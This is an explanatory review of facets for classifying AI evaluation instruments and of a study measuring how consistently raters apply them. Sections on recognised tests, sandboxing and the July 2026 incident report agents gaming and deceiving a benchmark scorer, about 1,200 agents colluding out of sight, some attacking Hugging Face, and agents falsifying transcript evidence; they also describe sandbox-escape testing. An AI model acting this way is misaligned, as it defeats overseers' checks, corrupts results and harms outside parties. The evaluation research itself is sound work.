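| Test | 2022 realism | Task origin | Messiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot football | gamified, realistic or real-life | design | high: opponents, changing conditions, lasting mistakes |
| Real software bugs with automatic checks | realistic | sample | low: stable environment, clear scoring |
| Guessing a hidden formula with few attempts | toy | design | moderate: limited resource, no way to check |
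| Delivery robot on a city street | real-life | operation | high: traffic, weather, lasting mistakes |

The hidden formula is based on two of METR's tasks, which were among the hardest for models relative to the time people needed. These tasks don't much resemble anyone's job, but as in many jobs, the worker has to decide which information is worth getting.

### When people and models find different things difficult

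One experiment by Kwa and colleagues exposed an assumption behind the messiness factors. In the original task, a person or model searched a set of folders to answer a question about "the AR report". The researchers made a messier version by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names and removing the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes on average instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%.

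In the records of the runs, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file's actual name contained "ARA report", and guessed. When the question left out the name, o1 searched more broadly and found the file more often. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the new wording of the question, not from the scrambled names. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only about a hundred runs. If the researchers divided them evenly, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors. Still, the change that doubled the time people needed did not visibly harm the model's performance, so a messiness rating based on human difficulty can mislead.

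Realism also depends on what the worker knows beforehand. METR used some real repairs from its own software projects as test tasks. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. For one task, writing simple comments across ten files, maintainers needed less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, while models failed in all 30 attempts. An employee would normally have months of background knowledge, so a real task without that background is only partly a realistic test. Neither the 2022 scale nor task origin records whether the worker has that background.

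### Tests that the tested system recognises

Raters judge realism from a human point of view, but for some tests the important question is whether the system can tell it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to explore its isolated environment and work out what the environment was for. The researchers had blocked all external network access, leaving only internal connections to language models. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of research activity.

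Some of the evidence came from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. These were traces of a real organisation's computers, so making the environment look less artificial would not have removed them. The experiment shows that the clues were there, but not that an agent would investigate without being asked.

In a case from July 2026, recognising a test affected what AI systems did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. The tasks were openly tests, and the agents knew which benchmark they were in. They reasoned at length in writing about how they would be scored, drawing partly on the benchmark's published paper. Many agents put their effort into deceiving the scorer instead of solving the task, often because they had mistakenly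 been given an impossible task. The scorer apparently did not include one of the checks they were trying to evade.

How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on the test's purpose. A student who knows they are being examined can still show their knowledge of chemistry. But if an evaluator wants to know whether a system would misuse a customer's data when nobody is watching, recognition can invalidate the result. For such tests it would make sense to record recognition separately from realism, perhaps as the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test. That figure would depend on the model as well as the test, and it would be a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

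### Autonomy: company and freedom

In the 2022 rubric, autonomy describes whether the tested system works alone, with others such as people, or as a component of something larger. Burden and colleagues have a similar facet called "subject", with the values "system", "component" and "algorithm". "Algorithm", which the rubric lacks, covers general methods, such as a procedure for training neural networks, which evaluators assess through the systems that use them.

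The two facets don't match exactly. Burden and colleagues give a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, as an example of a component, since other software usually calls it. But in the annual SAT competition, solvers run by themselves on a set of formulas, so a rater using the 2022 rubric could reasonably choose "autonomous". The choice depends on whether the rater considers how the solver is normally used or how it runs in the test.

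Burden and colleagues have no equivalent of "coupled" under "subject" because they record the role of people elsewhere. They classify a study of whether a language model makes employees more productive as "operation" under task origin. A test in which a person questions the system, choosing each question based on the last answer, has an "interactive" protocol. This usefully separates a colleague, who contributes to the result, from an examiner, who tries to measure it.

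*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies benchmarks by "capability envelope", which is what the test allows an agent to do. People often call this autonomy too. The agent may be limited to producing text, or it may be able to use a fixed set of tools, use a broad or extensible set, or plan over many steps with a memory that lasts between interactions. Of the 40 benchmarks in the paper's main sample, 26 allow only a fixed set of tools and one allows only text.

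The value depends on whether the agent can do things that the designers did not list in advance, for instance by writing and running its own code, rather than on the number of tools. InjecAgent, which has 79 tools, therefore counts as fixed, while RAS-Eval, which has 75, counts as open. The top value is harder to apply because it combines planning and memory with the choice of tools, so an agent with three simple tools and a permanent memory has no obvious place on the scale.

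Company and freedom vary independently, as the following invented cases show.

| | Text only | Fixed tools | Open tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | A model sits a written examination | An agent books a trip with five booking functions | An agent sets up a server and can run any command |
| **With a person** | A doctor asks a model for a second opinion | A bank employee approves each payment that an agent prepares | A programmer and an agent work on the same code |

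A single autonomy score would combine two measures that can rank systems differently: whether a system works without human help and how freely it can act. The model in the written examination ranks above the programmer's assistant on the first and below it on the second. An employer who wants to know whether software can replace a worker needs to know if a person was helping. Someone assessing how much damage an agent could do needs to know what it could access, and a human partner makes little difference if that person approves everything without looking.

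It can also be unclear what counts as the system being rated. METR's tests combined each model with a "scaffold", a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Most models used a basic scaffold, but Kwa and colleagues gave o1 a more elaborate one because it seemed to struggle with tools. That scaffold had the model propose six possible actions, score them and carry out the best. The published result carries the model's name, but a rating of "autonomous" describes the model and scaffold together. A reader who applies the rating to the model alone will overestimate the model's autonomy.

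### Coverage of a domain, of risks and of work

The bank from the earlier example could define coverage of its customer service in three sensible ways. It could draw 1,000 test questions in proportion to what customers ask. If attempted fraud makes up 0.1% of enquiries, the test will contain about one fraud question. A safety team would find that useless and might want 200. A manager might object that both tests omit the hardest part of the job, which is finding out who in the bank has the authority to refund a disputed payment.

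Cohn and colleagues' coverage facet is about fair sampling, as in the proportional test. Only two of their instruments, ImageNet (photographs for testing image recognition) and LibriSpeech (recordings of English read aloud), received the value "biased" from every rater.

Whether LibriSpeech counts as representative depends on what it is meant to represent. Its stated aim is to provide read English speech for training and testing speech recognition. Audiobook recordings are a reasonable sample of read English, but as a sample of human speech they leave out conversation and most of the world's languages. The raters presumably had the broader target in mind. If a rubric instead used the organisers' own description as the target, organisers could change their rating from "biased" to "representative" by making a more modest claim, without changing the recordings. A rubric therefore needs to specify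 who defines the target.

Li and colleagues define coverage in terms of ten risks, which include harmful requests from users, malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and leaks of private data. A benchmark has primary coverage of a risk if it explicitly aims to test it, and secondary coverage if some of its cases involve it incidentally. Li and colleagues classify harm by its root cause, so an agent's deletion of a file by mistake and its deletion of the same file because of a hidden instruction fall under different risks, even though the damage is identical.

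Such a list is good for finding omissions, and Li and colleagues found very little coverage of robustness (consistently safe behaviour when circumstances change slightly). But they also warn that counting covered risks often overstates the depth of testing. A benchmark with one question on each of the ten risks would have complete coverage, while InjecAgent, which has 1,054 test cases, covers two. The count shows which subjects a benchmark includes, while the sampling idea concerns how well the items represent a subject, so a high value on one is not evidence of a high value on the other.

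The manager's concern corresponds to a scheme in *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes the technical difficulty of a task from the difficulty of doing it inside an organisation. In its example, an employee must work out the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and several other sources, some of which conflict or are confidential. The paper describes such work on six dimensions: how activities depend on one another, who has the information, who has the authority, what must happen when, whether interests conflict, and whether conditions change along the way.

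They also distinguish between what a benchmark's description only mentions, what it claims is part of the test, and what the benchmark measures with a separate result. For example, a description may be set in a busy office even though the model receives every relevant fact in the prompt. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, 118 (23%) claimed at least one of the six dimensions. Authority usually took the form of a written policy, and work with colleagues was almost absent. The percentage counts claims, so it doesn't measure how many benchmarks test the dimensions well. A benchmark can include conflicting interests in its tasks but report only one overall score, so readers can't tell how a model handled them.

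### The two meanings of "contaminated"

The 2022 value "contaminated" refers to interference from other skills, while Burden and colleagues use "data contamination" to mean the use of test material in training. Here, "training exposure" replaces "data contamination" to avoid confusion.

Cohn and colleagues' raters often chose "contaminated" for language benchmarks. One was PIQA, which tests knowledge of how physical objects behave, such as whether a shoe can hold a door open. The questions are in written English, so a system could know how doors and shoes behave and still fail because it reads poorly.

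A score can be too low because the test also requires skills it isn't meant to measure, or too high because the model was exposed to the test in training. For example, a model might understand 90% of the physical situations in a test but misread one question in five, whatever the situation, and get all of those wrong. It would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is too low as a measure of its physical understanding. Another model might be able to solve 60% of new questions but have memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, which is too high. Unwanted skills can also raise a score, as when a model spots the right option from its wording, but training exposure rarely lowers one.

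They also call for different checks. An evaluator can test for the influence of reading skill by simplifying the language and seeing whether the score changes, and for training exposure by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the results. The influence of an unwanted skill depends mainly on how the test relates to its construct, while training exposure depends on the model, since the same questions can be absent from one model's training data and present in its successor's.

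### An instrument whose classification changed

SWE-bench Verified shows why a classification needs a date. OpenAI released this filtered version of an older benchmark in 2024, and in 2025 Kwa and colleagues called it an industry standard. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to the research group Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Its reasons were that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the automatic tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

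Training exposure can grow while the benchmark stays the same, because developers keep training new models on new data. The problems in SWE-bench Verified came from public software projects, so a model could encounter a problem and its solution in training even if nobody deliberately included the benchmark in its training data. A rater who found little exposure in 2024 may have been right about the models of the time, so each exposure rating needs a date and the name of a model.

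The faulty tests, by contrast, were already faulty before 2026. If a correct program fails because it doesn't match some detail that the test expects, the score partly reflects the ability to guess that detail. A rater who called the benchmark "specific" in 2024 would therefore have been wrong even then, though the documentation may have given no sign of it. That rating needs to be corrected, not just supplemented with a newer one.

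Even the difficulty labels depend on how well the engineer knows the code. Contractors estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know it. METR gave four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group to skilled people without that preparation, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to justify a general correction, but a rater who called the benchmark "ablatable" because of these labels would need to record whose time the labels estimate.

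Most of the other 2022 facets are unchanged. The set of problems is still fixed, the scoring is still automatic, and the same system would probably still get a similar score if tested twice. A benchmark can therefore lose most of its usefulness while nearly all its descriptive values stay the same.

### Keeping influences out and keeping effects in

In the 2022 rubric, containedness is about outside influences on the result, such as the weather or changing information on the internet. "Partial interference" means outside factors are present but do not significantly affect the results.

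Sandboxing is about influences in the other direction. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a post from August 2025, defines sandboxes as isolated environments for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. They are meant to limit a model's access to external systems and data. The two kinds of containment protect different things, so a test can have either without the other.

| | Sandboxed | Not sandboxed |
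|---|---|---|
| **Outside factors cannot affect the result** | An agent repairs stored code on a disposable virtual machine | An agent repairs the same code on a researcher's own computer, with access to all files |
| **Outside factors can affect the result** | An agent reads live web pages but cannot change anything | A delivery robot works on a public street |

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping into or damaging the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls its contact with other systems, including the internet. An evaluator can set each axis separately. A model that only answers questions needs little host isolation because it runs no code. An agent that researches topics online needs some network access and may need stronger isolation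 on the other axes.

In AISI's design, the program that manages the test stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. AISI's main concern in 2025 was that agents would cause damage by accident. But it also tests whether agents can escape, and in March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench for this purpose. In such a test the sandbox is part of the task, so the evaluators need another barrier around it. The label "sandboxed" alone therefore doesn't distinguish the barrier under test from the one that protects everybody else.

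Li and colleagues' scheme uses "sandboxed" in a third sense, as a level of realism one step below tests with real tools in software containers. AISI would also call such a container a sandbox, so a test that AISI describes as "sandboxed" could sit one level above "sandboxed" in Li and colleagues' scheme.

### A cyber test with a setup error

A test can be well isolated and still not measure what its makers intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the test's makers had reviewed the network's security design and had not planted a way in, and that they tested the models with their safeguards against cyber misuse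 disabled.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. However, a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) from the news site Thesis9.

This mistake made the task easier than the designers had intended, and neither kind of containment covers it. A rater could still choose "fully contained", because the mistake was not an outside influence during the test. Sandboxing did not fail either, since a head start within the simulated network gives a model no access to anything beyond it. If all three models had the same advantage, comparing them is still informative, but the result is weaker evidence of how the successful models would do from the intended starting point. An evaluation record needs a place for departures from the plan, because a classification of the published design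 would not show them.

The network also had no security team watching it, which limited its realism even though it was elaborate. In METR's terms, no opponent was there to exploit the model's mistakes.

### The July 2026 incident

Both kinds of containment failed in the ExploitGym tests that METR investigated. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and said the models had been running without the safeguards it uses in its products.

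The attack on an outside company was a failure of sandboxing. The communication was also a failure of containedness, because one agent's result could depend on what other agents had found. This affects the statistics even if nobody outside is harmed, because the usual calculation of uncertainty assumes independent runs. If *n* runs have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information on the success rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent runs. With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five independent runs.

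The incident also exposed a gap in the definitions. The 2022 examples of outside factors are people, online data and the weather, so a rater might not think to include other copies of the tested system. AISI's network axis could cover them, but only if the evaluator treats parallel runs as external to one another. A rubric could avoid this ambiguity by recording isolation between runs separately.

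Autonomy is also uncertain. Each agent was meant to work alone, which is "autonomous" in the 2022 sense, but agents that share information and divide up work are "coupled". Someone classifying ExploitGym from its documentation would have missed this, because OpenAI's setup for running the benchmark was not part of the benchmark. Another organisation could run the same tasks with proper isolation. Evaluators should therefore rate containment, and sometimes autonomy, for each run as well as for the instrument.

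METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. The tested agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. A rater who wants to know whether a run was contained therefore needs records that the tested system could not alter.

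## A rating study with four raters and 36 instruments

Cohn and colleagues tested their eighteen facets by having four people rate 23 instruments, and Cohn and Hernández-Orallo later reported on an enlarged sample of 36. The raters agreed on almost every instrument for some facets and on fewer than half for three others. But the facets with the highest agreement were mostly those on which nearly all the instruments look alike, so the raw figures need a correction for chance, which neither publication made.

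### Choosing the instruments

Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo coordinated the study and selected instruments using four criteria. Progress on an instrument had to suggest a noteworthy change in what AI can do generally, and the sample had to include varied domains, formats and kinds of problem. They also preferred instruments that were popular, judged partly by citations, and still in use. They found candidates in online repositories, surveys, conference competitions and the work of two measurement institutes, NIST in the United States and LNE in France.

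The 36 instruments consist of 20 competitions, 12 benchmarks and 10 datasets, with some counted as two types. Twelve involve reasoning, eleven language, seven robotics, six video games and five vision, while only one concerns social and emotional skills. They range from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, to ROSE, a contest for agricultural robots.

These criteria affected what the study could find. Tests that manufacturers use to certify products seldom get many citations, and the coordinators recognised that industrial instruments might be less popular than academic ones. As these criteria would suggest, nearly every instrument in the sample exists to foster research.

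### How the raters worked

The four raters were undergraduate and graduate students in AI-related subjects, whom the coordinators chose after interviews. They were also co-authors of the 2022 paper. For each instrument they received some basic information, such as its main sources and what it measures, and then chose a value on every facet. They worked through the instruments in batches:

- **Batch 1 (2 instruments, four raters):** the coordinators had already used these two to develop the facets, and gave the raters feedback before they continued.
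- **Batch 2 (11 instruments, four raters):** the raters worked independently.
- **Batch 3 (10 instruments, two raters each):** the coordinators considered agreement good enough to halve the number of raters. Each rater had five instruments and shared one or two with each of the others.
- **Batch 4 (13 instruments, two raters each):** this batch brought the OECD sample to 36.

The coordinators changed the rubric between batches, mostly to clarify descriptions but in a few cases to rename values or change how many there were. After each change, the raters had to revisit their earlier ratings, which kept all the ratings in line with the latest rubric. But it also meant the first thirteen instruments were used both to improve the rubric and to measure how well it worked, so batch 3 is closer to a fresh test.

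After rating independently, the raters could compare their answers. The coordinators asked them to look for misunderstandings rather than reach a consensus. The raters changed only a few values, so most real differences of opinion remained in the results. However, the published agreement figures use the ratings after discussion, so they probably overstate how much the raters agreed independently.

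### Four ratings of one instrument

In slides for a July 2022 workshop, Cohn and colleagues gave all four raters' values for the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical item says that a trophy would not fit into a case because it was too big, or too small, and the system has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the case. The raters agreed unanimously on eleven facets and disagreed on these seven:

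| Facet | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | capability | capability | task performance | capability |
| Coverage | biased | biased | biased | representative |
| Specificity | contaminated | contaminated | specific | contaminated |
| Realism | realistic | toy | real-life | realistic |
| Reliability | reliable | N/A | reliable | reliable |
| Variation | fixed | fixed | procedural | fixed |
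| Adjustability | unstructured | unstructured | adaptive | unstructured |

If the columns keep the raters in the same order throughout, the third rater was alone on four facets and chose an extreme value on realism. Two of these differences amount to one, because the rubric ties "specific" to "task performance". The rater's choices of "procedural" and "adaptive" are harder to explain, since the instrument is a fixed collection of sentences, and they look more like misunderstandings than differences of opinion.

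This was also one of the two instruments the coordinators had used to develop the facets and give feedback, so it should have been among the easier ones to rate.

### Agreement on the first 23 instruments

The next table gives the number of instruments on which all the raters chose the same value.

| Facet | Four raters (13 instruments) | Two raters (10 instruments) | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 12 | 10 | 22 |
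| Judgeability | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Containedness | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Objectivity | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Progression | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Autonomy | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Antecedents | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Reference | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Realism | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Reliability | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Partiality | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Reproducibility | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Variation | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Coverage | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Specificity | 7 | 5 | 12 |
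| Adjustability | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Ambition | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Averaged over all eighteen facets, the raters were unanimous 73% of the time. Without the five facets at the top, the figure is 65%.

At the extremes, agreement was higher on facets with more values to choose from, contrary to what one might expect. Realism has four values and reached 18, while coverage, specificity, ambition and capability have two each and are among the five facets with the lowest agreement.

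The two middle columns are not directly comparable, because four people are less likely to all agree than two. All else being equal, the share of unanimous instruments should have been higher in the two-rater batch. It was for ambition and variation, but it hardly changed for capability (38% to 40%) and fell slightly for specificity (54% to 50%).

### Why the raters disagreed

Cohn and colleagues attribute the disagreements to similar values, poor documentation, conflicting sources, and facets that leave room for interpretation. For example, the makers of a language benchmark may have wanted to improve on the best current results, a short-term ambition, or to measure language understanding, a long-term one. Their documentation often supports either reading. For coverage and specificity, the instrument's own description was often not enough to choose a value, so the raters consulted the wider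 literature and sometimes used different sources.

A rubric could define a "long-term" goal, perhaps as one that the makers expected to take more than five years. Poor documentation is harder to deal with, because someone has to ask the organisers for the missing details.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo add that disagreement may reflect unresolved problems in AI evaluation. The raters found it easier to say what an instrument measured when it tested a narrow task than when it aimed at a broader capability. On this view, a split vote on specificity partly reflects the instrument. But it can also mean that one rater misread the rubric, and the published counts do not distinguish the two.

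### Correcting for chance

The 2022 paper reports only raw agreement, but it contains enough information to correct approximately for chance agreement. Kappa, which can be used for two raters, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

In the two-rater batch, the raters agreed on specificity for 5 of 10 instruments. Across all 23 instruments, about half of the ratings were "specific". Two people choosing at random at that rate would also agree half the time, so kappa is about 0. The raters agreed on coverage for 6 of 10. About 25% of all coverage ratings were "biased", which makes chance agreement 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about −0.07. Agreement on both facets was therefore no better than chance in this batch.

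Agreement looks better on the first thirteen instruments. The probability that all four raters agree by chance is 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for specificity and 0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.32 for coverage. Chance alone would therefore produce unanimity on about 1.6 of the thirteen instruments for specificity and 4.2 for coverage. The raters were unanimous on seven for each facet. Seven or more would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time for specificity, but about 9% of the time for coverage.

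Counting only unanimous votes ignores the difference between a 3–1 and a 2–2 split. The paper also reports how often at least three of the four raters agreed, so the splits can be recovered for facets with two values. On specificity there were seven unanimous votes, three 3–1 splits and three 2–2 splits. Four raters form six pairs. All six agree in a unanimous vote, three agree in a 3–1 split and two agree in a 2–2 split. The share of agreeing pairs is therefore (7 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 2) / (13 × 6) = 57/78, or 73%. The same method gives the other figures below.

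| Facet | Agreeing pairs, first 13 | Approximate kappa | Agreeing pairs, next 10 | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 64% | 0.28 | 40% | −0.20 |
| Specificity | 73% | 0.46 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Coverage | 76% | 0.35 | 60% | −0.07 |
| Purpose | 96% | −0.02 | 100% | undefined |

Purpose has the highest raw agreement, but its kappa is not meaningful because nearly every rating was "research". In the first thirteen instruments, one rater chose something else once, which was enough to make kappa slightly negative. In the next ten, every rating was "research".

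The paper does not give the share of each value for ambition. But chance agreement on a facet with two values is at least 50%, and only 56% of pairs agreed on the first thirteen instruments, so kappa was at most 0.13. These figures are all far below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff recommends for tentative conclusions.

The calculation assumes that each batch had the same shares of each value as the full set of 23 instruments, and Cohn and colleagues give those shares only roughly. This hardly matters for specificity in the two-rater batch, because an even split gives the highest kappa and any other split would make it negative. For coverage, kappa could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.20, depending on how many of the batch's ratings were "biased". The discussion between raters probably raised all the figures.

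The numbers are also small, so a result of 5 out of 10 for agreement on specificity is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. The apparent fall after the first thirteen instruments may therefore be due to chance, or to harder material, since half of the third batch were text datasets, for which specificity is especially difficult to judge. Either way, the third batch does not support the decision to use fewer raters for these facets.

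Raw agreement can be high even when the ratings vary across instruments. Most instruments have automated scoring, but manual scoring was more common among the robotics competitions, and the raters still agreed on judgeability for 22 of 23 instruments. If both raters chose "manual" or "mixed" for even one instrument in the third batch, kappa for that batch is 1. Judgeability is probably the best-supported facet in the study, which makes sense because competition rules normally state who does the scoring.

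### The gaps in the sample

Cohn and colleagues calculated the share of each value by dividing one vote per instrument equally among its raters. A share of 50% can therefore mean that half the instruments clearly have the value, or that the raters were evenly split on every instrument.

Several kinds of evaluation were rare among the 36 instruments. Almost no instrument adapted its questions to the system under test, and almost none generated new items or altered existing ones, for instance by adding noise to images. Few took place in real-life settings. Nearly all measured a system at one moment instead of following its development. Only one tested people and AI working together.

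The last two gaps are well supported within the sample, because the raters largely agreed on progression and autonomy. The finding that adaptive tests are scarce is also fairly secure, despite low agreement on adjustability, because the raters mainly disagreed about whether an instrument was unstructured or ablatable, neither of which is adaptive. Cohn and colleagues suggest that adaptive tests are rare because they are harder to run and require the organisers to know which items are most informative.

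Because the coordinators sought variety but also favoured popular instruments, the sample cannot establish how rare these tests are in AI as a whole.

The study also found that most instruments meant to measure a capability measured other skills too. This is plausible for language tests, which also depend on reading. But the finding combines two of the least reliable facets, capability and specificity, and they are associated partly because the rubric links them.

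### From 23 instruments to 36

Some results changed when the sample grew.

| Value | First 23 | All 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | about half | about two thirds |
| Biased coverage | about 25% | about 27% |
| Impartial | 80% | 90% |
| Realistic | about 80% | about 80% |
| People and AI working together | 1 instrument | 1 instrument |

The share of "contaminated" instruments fell from half of the first 23 (about 11.5) to a third of all 36 (12), so the thirteen new instruments added almost none. This is probably because of which instruments were chosen. All eight of the language-related instruments that Cohn and colleagues single out for contamination were in the first 23, while the additions included competitions in planning, theorem proving and grasping objects, where success is easier to define. The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that AI tests had become more specific.

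The figures for partiality are slightly inconsistent, since 20% of the first 23 instruments is 4.6, but 10% of all 36 is only 3.6. Either the percentages are heavily rounded or the raters changed some earlier values.

Agreement may have improved in the fourth batch. For the five least reliable facets, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo report disagreement on between a third and a half of the 36 instruments. The raters had already disagreed about capability on 14 of the first 23. To keep the total to 18 or fewer, they could have disagreed on at most four of the 13 new instruments, unless they also revised old ratings. They again discussed their answers before the final count, so any improvement may be partly due to discussion as well as experience.

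The sample is also dated, since most of its instruments appeared before 2020. It includes tests of agents that play games or control robots, but none of the language-model agents that now write software or search computer networks. The gaps existed among these instruments, but they are weak evidence about evaluation in 2026.

### How other fields compare

Researchers who review health questionnaires have faced the same problem on a larger scale. COSMIN is a checklist for judging how well a study has tested a questionnaire's reliability, validity and other properties. In *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN* (2010), Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues had 88 raters apply it to 75 randomly chosen articles. Each rater assessed three articles with a manual but no training. Mokkink and her colleagues, most of whom had developed the checklist, did not serve as raters because they felt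 too involved. This makes the study a harder test than the 2022 one, whose raters were co-authors and received feedback from the coordinators.

Raw agreement exceeded 80% on 68% of the 114 items, but kappa was below 0.40 on 70 items (61%). For example, raters reached 94% agreement on whether an article had evaluated measurement error, but kappa was 0.02. Uneven answers explain only some of the low kappas. More than three quarters of the ratings were the same on only 32 items, so that imbalance cannot explain at least 38 of the 70 low kappas.

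The raw percentages in the two studies are not comparable as published. Mokkink and colleagues measured agreement as the share of raters who gave the most common answer for each article, so two raters who disagree still score 50%. By this measure, the 2022 raters would score 81% on specificity, 85% on coverage and 75% on capability over the first 23 instruments. Specificity and coverage would pass Mokkink and colleagues' 80% threshold, even though agreement on both in the two-rater batch was no better than chance.

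As in Caban's survey of AI papers, raters agreed more on what a text states than on what they had to judge. They agreed completely (kappa 1) on whether a questionnaire had been translated both forwards and backwards. Kappa for whether a study had important flaws ranged from 0 to 0.42, depending on the property under study. Some raters probably guessed when an article left out the relevant information. Others may have followed the habits of their own field instead of the manual, for instance by accepting a widely used questionnaire as a "gold standard".

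Mokkink and colleagues also suspect that raters confused the quality of a study with the quality of the questionnaire being studied. A thorough study can find that a questionnaire does not cover its subject. Raters of AI benchmarks could make a similar mistake by marking down an instrument for poor documentation.

Raters agreed much more when using EMPRO, a 39-item tool for rating the questionnaires themselves. According to Mokkink and colleagues, panels of three or four raters assessed five well-known questionnaires, with intraclass correlations all above 0.75. But those correlations are for summary scores, in which disagreements on individual items can cancel out. The eighteen facets have no meaningful total, so disagreements on them cannot cancel out this way.

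Reviews of psychological tests provide a comparison with more evenly spread ratings. The *Mental Measurements Yearbook* publishes independent expert reviews of commercial tests. In *Reviewing the Test Reviews*, Hogan, DeStefano and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of these reviews for 50 tests and found positive but relatively weak agreement. The verdicts were spread almost evenly from very good to very bad, so the weak agreement cannot be a side effect of one value being very common.

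These fields usually add a step to resolve differences between raters, which the 2022 study left out. Under the *Test Review Form* (2013) of the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA), two reviewers assess a test independently, and an editor can call in a third if they differ significantly. EFPA (2025) has since updated its review model. In *Functional social support*, a review of versions of one questionnaire, pairs of experts rated each version with EMPRO, exchanged their ratings, and settled differences by discussion or with a third reviewer. Mokkink and colleagues recommend that two raters agree on a final rating.

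An agreed rating is convenient for a catalogue, because users want one answer for each facet. It is less useful for improving a rubric, because it hides which definitions led raters to disagree. Researchers can serve both purposes by publishing the independent ratings alongside the agreed ones.

### When experts disagree systematically

Adding raters works best if their errors are random, because a majority vote or an average then tends to remove them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the errors were not random. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors, each with a five-point scale. Although they had first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and practising together, reliability was poor on every factor, with single-rater intraclass correlations between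 0.087 and 0.295.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerns whether a response makes the AI's limitations clear. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

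Krippendorff's alpha on this factor was −0.203. A negative value can arise when raters rank the responses in opposite orders, but also when one rater is consistently stricter than another. Suppose one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2. They never agree, although pairs of scores drawn at random from all their ratings would match about half the time. Alpha is then about −1, even though neither rater has ranked anything. Cohen's kappa, which uses each rater's own distribution, would be 0. Researchers cannot tell from a coefficient alone what kind of disagreement occurred, so they need to look at each rater's answers.

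Averaging the ratings does not solve the problem either. The mean of a 4 from Rater A and a 2 from Rater C is 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues also found more disagreement on responses about suicide than on responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so the averages were less trustworthy where mistakes could do more harm.

They argue that further calibration would not help, because the psychiatrists held different but defensible clinical views. Their evidence is strong for boundaries, where the scores and interviews match closely. It is less clear for potential harm, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but elsewhere treats higher harm scores as meaning more harm. If 5 is best, Rater C was the most lenient of the three on harm, which fits poorly with the paper's account of a consistently strict rater. The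 study also had only three raters, and each rated every response once, so it cannot show whether they would give the same scores again.

The psychiatrists judged AI responses, not evaluation instruments, and their task involved values more directly than most of the eighteen facets do. Still, a rater of instruments could apply a standard just as consistently. A rater who believes that a percentage of correct answers can never reveal a capability would choose "task performance" almost every time, while one who goes by the makers' stated aims would often choose "capability". Counting each rater's choices would be an easy way to check whether this happened in 2022, but Cohn and colleagues published individual ratings for only the Winograd Schema Challenge.

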